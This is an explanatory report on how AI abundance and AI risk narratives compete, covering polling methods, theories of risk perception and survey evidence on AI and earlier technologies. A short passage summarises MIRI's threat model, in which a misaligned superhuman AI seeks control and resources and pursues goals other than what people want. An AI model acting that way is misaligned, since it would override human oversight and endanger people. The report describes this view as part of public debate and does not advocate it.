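# How stories of AI abundance and AI risk compete for elite and public opinion

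## The two stories, their audiences and how opinion is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. Most public argument about it is between two stories. In the abundance narrative, AI will bring large gains in wealth, health and knowledge, so the main danger is moving too slowly. In the risk narrative, AI threatens serious harm, from job loss and fraud now to loss of human control later, so caution is needed. The two compete for acceptance among the general public and elites, meaning the policymakers, company leaders, investors, large donors and technical experts who have unusual influence over the technology.

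Sociologists call this kind of rivalry a framing contest. A frame is a way of interpreting a subject too large to examine piece by piece. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up as the central moral debate. The interviewees struggled to keep up with new information and to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and a frame offers a quick answer to both problems.

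### The abundance narrative

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the abundance narrative its best-known form in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his account, better technology lets each worker produce more, which lowers prices and so has the same effect as raising everybody's income. Cheap intelligence and cheap energy then feed each other until physical goods cost about as much as pencils. AI also helps find cures, so he says that slowing it will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

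Andreessen argues that people would have work at any level of technology because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. This principle implies that people will still have something to sell, but it does not guarantee that they will earn enough to live on.

Andreessen credits markets and entrepreneurs, and cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He insists that he blames ideas, not bad people. Those ideas are central planning, "tech ethics", "existential risk" and above all the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until somebody has shown it to be safe. His view implies leaving developers free and refusing any deliberate slowdown.

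Companies and governments tell narrower versions. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar defines abundance as AI that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. She argues that lower prices bring in more users, and that the revenue from them pays for better and cheaper models. The day before the piece was published, OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80%. Friar's claim is about the price of AI itself, so it is much easier to check than Andreessen's claim about the price of everything. Cheap AI makes housing or food cheap only if AI can do the costly parts of building and farming. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* presents abundance as a national goal. It says the United States is in a race for dominance in AI and that winning will bring "human flourishing", prosperity and security. In this version, the danger of moving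 slowly is losing to a rival country.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, in which a listener can accept one link and reject the next. One speaker argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental work) would speed up material progress, which would end scarcity and thereby ease conflicts between groups with different values. Another argued for narrow systems, which are built for one task and open to checking, because they could solve valuable problems without the dangers of a general system. Both speakers are hopeful about AI, but they would vote for quite different laws.

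### Three risk narratives

Researchers divide the fears in different ways. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found four narratives about AI in public debate, and the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes three of them: existential risk, rapid acceleration, and real and immediate harms to society. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) lists mass unemployment as a separate narrative, alongside utopia and dystopia. This separation is useful because people who fear for their livelihoods do not necessarily fear biased algorithms or a machine revolt.

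**Present harms.** People who tell this story point to damage that AI already does: surveillance, biased decisions, faked images, exploited labour and the concentration of power in a few firms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", and reports her view that the danger lies with a few companies. People in this camp want rules for systems already in use, and some also want a right to refuse to build harmful ones. They also criticise those who warn of extinction. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. It argues that both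 attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch still takes long-term risks seriously, and objects to extreme optimism as much as to extreme pessimism.

**Economic loss.** In this story, AI causes harm even though it works as intended. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who expects nearly every human to become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. Lin added: "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." This story and the abundance narrative share the same prediction about output but differ on who receives the gains. Possible policies include income support, taxes on AI profits and stronger bargaining rights for workers. Andreessen rejects one form of income support, universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody),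 and compares those who would live on it to "zoo animals".

**Catastrophe.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that warns of extinction, argues that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful. In MIRI's account, a system smarter than humans whose goals do not match human welfare would seek control and resources. Humanity could die as a side effect, because keeping people alive would rarely be the most efficient way for the system to reach its goals. MIRI blames developers who race ahead without treating the problem seriously, and expects them to lose along with everyone else.

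One critic quoted in *Why They Disagree* calls it incoherent to suppose that an AI could be clever enough to cure cancer but not see that the cure must not kill everybody. The usual reply is that an AI may fully understand what people want and still pursue something else. Much of the dispute is about whether developers can control what an AI pursues as well as what it knows.

MIRI wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence development. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning group, published a shorter demand on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The demand had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

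In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared Andreessen's manifesto with a text by MIRI and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They found that each writer treats the future as more or less settled unless people adopt that writer's remedy. The study covers only one text by prominent advocates from each camp, so it cannot show what their followers believe.

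### Hope and fear in the same person

The two stories don't divide people into two groups, because the same person or document can tell both. The preface to the *Statement on Superintelligence* acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" before it lists economic obsolescence, loss of control and extinction. In a 2025 post covered by TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that whole classes of jobs would go away and that "we'll all get better stuff".

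Suppose 70 out of 100 people expect AI to cure diseases and 60 expect it to destroy jobs. At least 30 must expect both, because 70 and 60 add up to 130. A single question about whether AI will do more good or more harm would not show that these people expect both.

Partisans often attribute the other side's beliefs to money. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in the business magazine Fortune, says that everyone who spreads the story of doom is selling something, and promises "the most magical age in human history". Brian Merchant, a labour-minded critic rather than an optimist, also distrusts the extinction story, and argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accuses industry insiders of promoting the attacks on those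 who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups spread the warnings too. Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in it, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make those claims false.

### Audiences and what winning means

The same text can carry different promises to different readers. In *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), Axios read one essay as Altman telling technologists to trust that astonishing systems are coming, investors to stop worrying about the next quarter, and everyone else to hold on for better schooling and health care. A campaigner's measure of success depends on which of these groups they want to persuade, because each group controls different things.

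| Audience | What its members control | What a win would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | Laws, regulations, public money | A law or budget that follows one story |
| Donors | Grants and campaign money | Funds moving to one side's groups or candidates |
| Investors | Capital for companies and data centres | Money and high valuations for fast builders, or conditions on safety |
| Experts | Technical credibility, their own labour | Changed forecasts, signatures, a change of job |
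| The public | Votes, purchases, local consent | Belief, salience and votes |

Belief is what people think is true, and salience is how much an issue matters to them compared with others. If 80 of 100 voters distrust AI but only 3 would choose a candidate because of it, the risk narrative is widely believed but has little political effect. A small group that cares intensely can have more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that readings of AI gain political force when they produce coalitions, policy demands and collective action. How a story gets from print into law is poorly understood. Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic ideas like those of the three camps in policy from Brussels to Beijing, but could not tell whether the ideas arrived through lobbying, the press or some other route.

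### Samples and the margin of error

Claims about who believes which story rest mostly on surveys, whose reliability depends on how they recruit respondents. For a probability sample, pollsters draw names, addresses or telephone numbers at random from the population, while an opt-in panel takes anyone who signs up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded opt-in polls and gave an example of how they can mislead. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so researchers who survey them must draw up their own list. The expert–public gap (the difference between the shares of experts and of the public who give the same answer) depends partly on whom they include.

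Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by some amount, by luck. The margin of error is the usual measure of that luck, or the pollster's "wiggle room", as Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, put it. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root gives the typical size of the error due to chance, and about 95% of sample results fall within 1.96 times that distance of the true value. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people say AI worries them, so *p* is 0.5. Then 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 is 0.00025, its square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031. The margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, for a range of 46.9% to 53.1%, the same figures as in Forum Research's *Margin Of Error*. Halving the margin takes four times as many people because of the square root.

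Margins of error are wider for comparisons and subgroups than for a single figure from the full sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin for the gap between two answers in one poll at about twice the margin for a single answer, so a 5-point lead in a poll with a 3-point margin may be due to chance. A subgroup of 160 people has a margin of about 8 points. If worry rises from 50% to 53% between two separate polls of 1,000 people, the margin on the change is about 4.4 points, so opinion may not have changed.

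Weighting widens the margin of error further. Suppose graduates are 40% of a population but 600 of the 1,000 people who answer a poll. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half, so that graduates make up 40% of the weighted sample. That sample is about as precise as an unweighted one of 857 people, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points.

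The margin-of-error formula covers only chance differences in who is sampled. It leaves out errors from people pollsters cannot reach, people who refuse, dishonest answers and bad questions. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign election polls in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points, about double the usual stated figure. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). The formula has no basis for opt-in polls, and PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* notes that some of them publish no margin.

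### Wording and sponsors

In a group of 100 people, 30 might be firmly worried about AI, 10 firmly hopeful and 60 undecided between the two. A pollster who offers "equally worried and hopeful" as a middle answer will report 30% worried and 10% hopeful. A pollster who leaves it out forces the 60 to choose, and if 40 of them lean towards worry, the result is 70% worried and 30% hopeful. The hopeful share triples even though nobody has changed their mind. Roser saw such effects across five US surveys, though negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

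Small changes in wording also disturb trends. When Pew first asked about concern and excitement in 2021, it included a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which it later dropped. Many respondents also have no settled view on AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "Not sure" as an answer.

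A sponsor with a stake in a poll's result can influence it through question wording and selective publication. "Should companies test dangerous AI before release?" and "Should officials delay new medical AI?" could describe the same law, but would probably get different answers. A sponsor can also ask ten questions and publish only the three it likes. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a release from the Future of Life Institute, presented the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence together with a supporting poll. That does not make the poll wrong, but readers should look for the full questionnaire and for independent surveys that agree.

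### Experiments, effect sizes and coefficients

A framing experiment tests whether reading a story changes people's opinions by randomly assigning what they read. A survey that finds more hope among people who read about AI cures can't show that the reading caused it, since hopeful people may seek out such articles. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their later answers comes from either the text or chance. If 500 people read about cures and 500 read nothing, and support for slowing AI is 55% in one group and 60% in the other, chance could explain the 5-point difference, because its margin of error is about 6 points.

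Random assignment differs from random sampling, so an experiment on an opt-in panel can show that a text changed opinions on that panel but leave open whether it would do so across the country. Most experiments also show each person one message, whereas real debate usually involves competitive framing, in which the same person hears both sides.

Researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations because studies use different answer scales. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Suppose people rate their worry from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 2.5 and 5.5. A message that raises the average to 4.3 has an effect of 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. The middle person in the group that read the message would be more worried than about 58% of those who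 did not read it. That shift is small for any one person but could matter in a close vote.

Researchers cannot randomly assign traits such as age or trust in companies, so they use regression, which estimates how an answer varies with one trait while holding the other measured traits constant. Suppose that, among people of the same age, worry falls by 0.225 points for each extra point of trust on a scale from 0 to 10. If the standard deviation is 2 for trust and 1.5 for worry, the standardised regression coefficient is −0.225 × 2 / 1.5, or −0.30. This means that people one standard deviation higher in trust are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations lower in worry. Unlike an effect size from an experiment, this coefficient does not show cause. Trust may reduce worry, worry may reduce trust, or losing a job may both lower trust and raise worry.

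## How people judge the risk of a technology: theories since the 1970s and their tests on AI

Most theories of how people judge a technology's risks grew out of the dispute over nuclear power. In the 1960s and 1970s engineers calculated that reactors were less dangerous than many everyday activities, yet public opposition grew. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used records of accidents and spending to try to work out how much risk society accepts. He assumed that people had already reached a roughly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. On that assumption, he concluded that people tolerate much greater risks when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them.

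But people may put up with a risk only because they have never heard of it or cannot escape it. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) therefore directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The approach became known as the psychometric paradigm because it measures perceived risk with rating scales, much as psychologists measure personality.

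### Dread and the unknown

The method has four steps:

1. Participants order the activities from least to most risky, give the safest a score of 10 and score the others in proportion. A score of 200 means twenty times as risky as the safest.
2. They rate each activity on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, whether it could kill many people at once and whether people dread it.
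3. The researchers average the ratings for each activity and look for qualities that rise and fall together. Voluntary risks, for instance, usually also score as well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few underlying ones, reduces the nine qualities to two factors. Later and larger studies labelled them dread (uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal) and unknown (new, unfamiliar, poorly understood).
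4. The researchers compare these ratings with the risk scores from the first step.

In *Rating the Risks*, first published in 1979, the same group extended the study to students, members of a business club and professional risk experts. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Lay people's scores followed deaths only moderately. The researchers could predict the scores of the League members and students almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

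Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and less dreadful. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, the business club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky. Much of this gap came from what people imagined could go wrong. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

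So the experts were largely estimating annual deaths, while lay people were also asking how bad things could get and who would be in control. Both questions are reasonable, and experts make mistakes too. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) analysed biases in the judgements of both groups.

The main criticism of the paradigm is that it averages people's ratings of each hazard, which removes nearly all the disagreement between them. A near-perfect fit to these averages shows why nuclear power frightens people more than X-rays, but not why some people fear nuclear power and others don't. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that dread and novelty explain much less when researchers analyse individuals' ratings. Dread may also be partly the same thing as perceived risk, which would help explain why one predicts the other.

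If people judge AI as they judged nuclear power, stories of AI catastrophe have an advantage because they describe a danger that is new, involuntary, poorly understood, uncontrollable and fatal to very many people at once. Pointing out that AI has killed few people so far would not reassure anyone who fears the worst case.

### The affect heuristic

In the real world, risk and benefit tend to rise together if they are related at all, since people ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. But people tend to think that the riskier something is, the less useful it is. They tend to see alcohol and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and antibiotics as useful and safe. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this inverse relation depended on whether people liked the activity in general. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic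 in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people derive both judgments from one overall good or bad feeling, called affect, instead of working out risks and benefits separately.

An alternative explanation is that people do reason about both risks and benefits, but report a net figure when asked about either. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish the explanations. In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Hurried people have less time to reason and should rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it (a correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The difference was only on the edge of statistical significance, but when correlations were calculated item by item, 19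 of the 23 were more negative under time pressure.

The other experiment matters more for persuasion. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10 for risk and for benefit. Each student then read short texts that covered only risk or only benefit, and rated everything again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its uses. Among its readers, average perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and average perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Another text, an early abundance message, described nuclear energy as almost unlimited and as a source of national prosperity. It didn't mention safety, but its readers came to see nuclear power as less risky.

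Results varied a lot around the averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved opposite to the prediction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text worked as the theory predicts:

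| Text | Rating it did not mention | Average change (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The exception was that readers who learned a technology was less useful than they had thought did not come to see it as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling.

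The theory predicts that a message about cures or growth will make AI look safer, even if it addresses no dangers. A warning should make AI look less useful as well as more dangerous. If the replication's results also hold for AI, critics who call AI overhyped will lower people's hopes without raising their fears. The effects in the table are modest, though, and they come from people who answered right after reading one-sided texts. Neither team showed that feelings caused the changes. People might also sensibly infer that society would not rely on an energy source unless it were reasonably safe.

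### Worldviews

Cultural theory starts from social groups instead of hazards. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can worry about, and that people focus on the ones that help justify their preferred way of life. In this theory, people who want an equal society and distrust large organisations will fear industrial pollution because it gives them a reason to restrain big business. Those who prize free markets will worry more about regulation, and those who prize order about crime and disobedience. The theory's main weakness is that people's worldviews, as measured in surveys, explained only a small share of the differences in perceived risk.

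Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made the idea easier to test. In Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people credit or dismiss evidence according to the kind of social order they favour, partly because disagreeing with their own group hurts them socially. Kahan places people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about, Kahan and colleagues gave some participants balanced information about risks and benefits and others almost none. Among participants given almost no information, opinions differed little by worldview. Among those who read the balanced text, hierarchical individualists came to see more benefit and egalitarian communitarians more risk.

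Critics such as the psychologist Sander van der Linden object that the argument is circular. Researchers measure worldview by asking about equality and government interference, but the answers are themselves political attitudes. Using people's views on government regulation to explain their views on regulating a risky industry does not explain much.

Cultural cognition predicts a different response to abundance messages than the affect heuristic does. Andreessen's manifesto, for example, ties its promises to praise of markets. An individualist may accept both, while an egalitarian may reject the promised cures along with the politics. Balanced information would then push their views further apart, which may be one source of political differences over AI.

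### Trust and publicity

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a reactor or an AI system is safe. The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist argued that they use trust as a shortcut, judging the risk by whether they think the people in charge are competent and share their values. Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested this in 2000 by asking students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit for hazards the students knew little about, but had no clear relation to either for hazards they knew well.

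The main objection to Siegrist's view is that people distrust a technology's regulators because they already dislike the technology. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, who studied British attitudes to genetically modified food, argued this in 2005. If they are right, winning people's trust would do little to change their minds. If Siegrist is right, the reputation of AI companies matters more than the content of their messages, though reputation should matter less as people use AI more and become familiar with it.

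All these theories concern individual psychology. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked how a single event comes to alarm the public. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through released radiation, but it devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power.

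In their account, the effects of such an event grow in two stages. First, scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on information about it, each selecting and altering what they pass on. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the subject calls up strong images, such as mushroom clouds. In the second stage, people interpret what they have heard and act on it. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause much more lasting disturbance than a train crash that kills many, because people think they understand trains but take the small accident as a sign of worse to come. Protests, new rules and lost sales follow, and these become news in turn. The effects can reach firms that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers at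 first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%.

The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious dangers that drew little public interest.

The main criticism is that the framework can explain almost any outcome. Growing alarm counts as society amplifying the risk, and fading alarm as society weakening it. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a later theory could predict public reactions. They also denied that there is a "true" risk apart from the social one, which makes it hard to say what has been amplified.

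### A German survey of 71 statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied part of this research to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 1,100 people from an online pool in Germany, matched to the population on age, gender, education and similar traits. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted all answers to a scale from −100% to +100%. The group has also compared the public's ratings with those of AI experts.

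The average statement scored +34.7% for risk, −5.2% for benefit and −19.7% for overall value. Only 16 of the 71 had a positive overall value. The list included many unpleasant prospects, so these averages depend on what the researchers chose to ask about. Individual statements are more informative:

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +19.7% | +5.2% | +31.1% | +23.8% |
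| carries out medical diagnoses | +47.0% | +20.9% | +32.3% | +16.0% |
| raises our standard of living | +11.5% | +18.1% | +16.7% | +3.4% |
| creates many jobs | −30.5% | +29.0% | +2.0% | −4.9% |
| increases the wealth of many people | −18.4% | +25.0% | +4.3% | −9.5% |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7% | +48.7% | −13.6% | −33.5% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | +42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1% | +57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% |
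| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |

The abundance narrative fared well on health but badly on money. Participants thought AI was unlikely to make many people richer, and rated that prospect slightly negative. Brauner and colleagues did not ask why. Participants may have doubted the promise or suspected that others would get the wealth. On risk, they leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control but not towards expecting it to destroy humanity. When asked what AI governance should focus on, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency.

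The inverse relation between risk and benefit appeared here too. Statements with higher average risk had lower average benefit (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit (−0.64). Perceived likelihood had no significant relation to overall value, so persuading people that powerful AI is coming would not necessarily change how much they like it.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how far risk and benefit account for overall value. With percentages written as decimals, their equation is:

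value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

For "carries out medical diagnoses", risk is 0.209 and benefit is 0.323. The risk term is −0.490 × 0.209, or −0.102, and the benefit term is 0.672 × 0.323, or +0.217. The last term, which allows the effect of benefit to depend on risk, adds 0.009. With the constant of 0.012, the terms sum to 0.136, a predicted overall value of 13.6%. The actual value was 16.0%.

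If a campaign about early cancer detection raised the perceived benefit by 10 points, to 0.423, the prediction would rise to 20.6%. If the affect heuristic also lowered perceived risk by 5 points, the prediction would be 22.8%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the equation describes differences between statements, not the effect of changing people's minds.

Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variation in value between statements. That figure is so high partly because it is based on averages, as critics noted of the nuclear studies. Among individuals, benefit alone had a correlation of 0.87 with overall value, which corresponds to about 76% of the variation. This is still very high, perhaps suspiciously so, because people gave all the ratings together, quickly and on similar scales. "Useful" and "positive" may have meant nearly the same thing to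 them, and one overall feeling would produce the same pattern. Age, gender and confidence with technology and AI explained only 6% to 10% of the differences between individuals.

The coefficient for benefit (0.672) is larger than the one for risk (0.490), and Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating benefits is the key to more positive attitudes. That is encouraging for people who promote the abundance narrative. But in the equation, risk lowers the value of the average statement by about 17 points and benefit lowers it by only about 3 more, because the average statement scored far from zero on risk and close to zero on benefit. This evidence suggests that the public would respond to benefits if it saw more of them.

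### Germany and China

For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the same team put the 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. They recruited participants through friends, colleagues and family, so both groups were young and well educated.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | +18.4% | +3.5% |
| Average benefit | +7.1% | +21.5% |
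| Average overall value | −11.9% | +19.7% |
| Constant | −0.103 | +0.103 |
| Coefficient for risk | −0.337 | −0.463 |
| Coefficient for benefit | +0.715 | +0.484 |
| Variance explained | 83.9% | 63.0% |

Brauner and colleagues conclude that German participants gave benefit much more weight than risk, while Chinese participants weighed the two about equally. The evidence for different weights is thin. Based on the paper's standard errors (the typical size of a chance error in each coefficient), the gap between the countries is about 1 standard error for risk and 1.8 for benefit, both below the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. The risk coefficient in the large German survey was −0.490, closer to the Chinese figure than to the small German group's. Each statement also had only about a dozen ratings per country. The few Germans who rated "knows my secrets" all gave it the lowest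 possible value.

The difference in the constant is more convincing. If both groups rated a statement zero for risk and zero for benefit, the equations would predict an overall value of about −10% in Germany and +10% in China. Something other than perceived risk and benefit made the Chinese participants more favourable. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government, which other studies have linked to positive views of AI, but they did not measure it. They did measure trust in other people, which barely differed between the two groups. They also cite a much larger survey of 20 countries, by S. Wang (2025), in which age, sex and education explained views of AI better than national culture did.

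### Tests on AI and arguments by analogy

The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit has the strongest support in research on AI, since it appeared in both surveys. The evidence that the affect heuristic explains this relation is weaker, because neither survey measured feelings separately or changed what people knew. Repeating the Oregon experiment with texts about AI would test the explanation more directly.

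The two factors of the psychometric paradigm apply to AI mostly by analogy. Brauner and colleagues borrowed the method of having people rate many items, but asked about none of the nine qualities, so their results cannot show whether dread makes people fear AI. The unknown factor has some support. Krieger and colleagues (2024) combined studies of AI systems built for specific tasks and found that familiarity lowers perceived risk. Trust also lowered it, as Siegrist's theory predicts, while privacy concerns raised it. However, most research on trust and AI is correlational and does not answer Poortinga and Pidgeon's objection.

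Cultural cognition has passed a test on AI, but an easier one than Kahan set for nanotechnology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022) found that individualism, egalitarianism and a general suspicion of technology help to explain Americans' attitudes to AI. This links worldviews to attitudes, but it does not show the theory's central claim, that people with different worldviews draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The Germany–China comparison does not test that claim either, because it uses nationality in place of worldview.

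Social amplification is the hardest of these theories to test because it covers everything from news reports to lost sales. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) examined newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative, which fits the theory's first stage. To test the second stage, researchers would need to follow particular AI incidents from the headlines into public opinion, regulation and company costs, and to include incidents that went unnoticed.

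## Nuclear power, modified crops and vaccines: earlier gaps between experts and the public

The widest American comparison of scientists' and the public's views on technology predates the current argument about AI. In August 2014 the Pew Research Center telephoned 2,002 adults, then put many of the same questions online to 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Pew's *An elaboration of the findings in the AAAS member survey* reports that the two groups differed on all 13 issues that allowed a direct comparison. The biggest gap, 51 percentage points, was over genetically modified (GM) food. The table takes its 2014 figures from Pew's *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015) and adds a more recent figure for the public.

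| View | AAAS members, 2014 | Public, 2014 | Gap | Public, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 points | 34% (2025) |
| The country should build more nuclear plants | 65% | 45% | 20 points | 59% (2025) |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | 18 points | 70% (2023) |

Only the nuclear questions are worded similarly enough to show a trend. The later figure on GM food comes from *Consumer Food Insights* (Balagtas, Hubbell and Wahdat, 2025), which asked members of an opt-in panel whether they agreed that GM food is safe. The later vaccine question, also from Pew, was about requirements for attending public school.

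The GM question is about a fact, while the other two are about policy. Two people could agree on every fact about reactor safety and still disagree about building a reactor, so part of the nuclear gap may reflect different values rather than different knowledge. Most AAAS members also do not specialise in crops, reactors or vaccines, though this may matter less than it seems. On climate change, where Pew could check, 89% of the earth scientists blamed human activity, against 87% of all members.

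Scientists do not support every technology more than the public does. Only 31% of AAAS members favoured increased use of fracking (breaking rock with pressurised fluid to release oil and gas), against 39% of the public, and their support for more offshore drilling was 20 points lower than the public's.

### Nuclear power

Americans were more willing to support nuclear power in general than a plant near their homes. A 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* found 48% in favour of building more plants and 31% against. A Gallup poll the same year found that 45% opposed a plant in their own area and 42% did not oppose one. Opposition to a local plant rose to 60% in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 73% in June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl reactor explosion.

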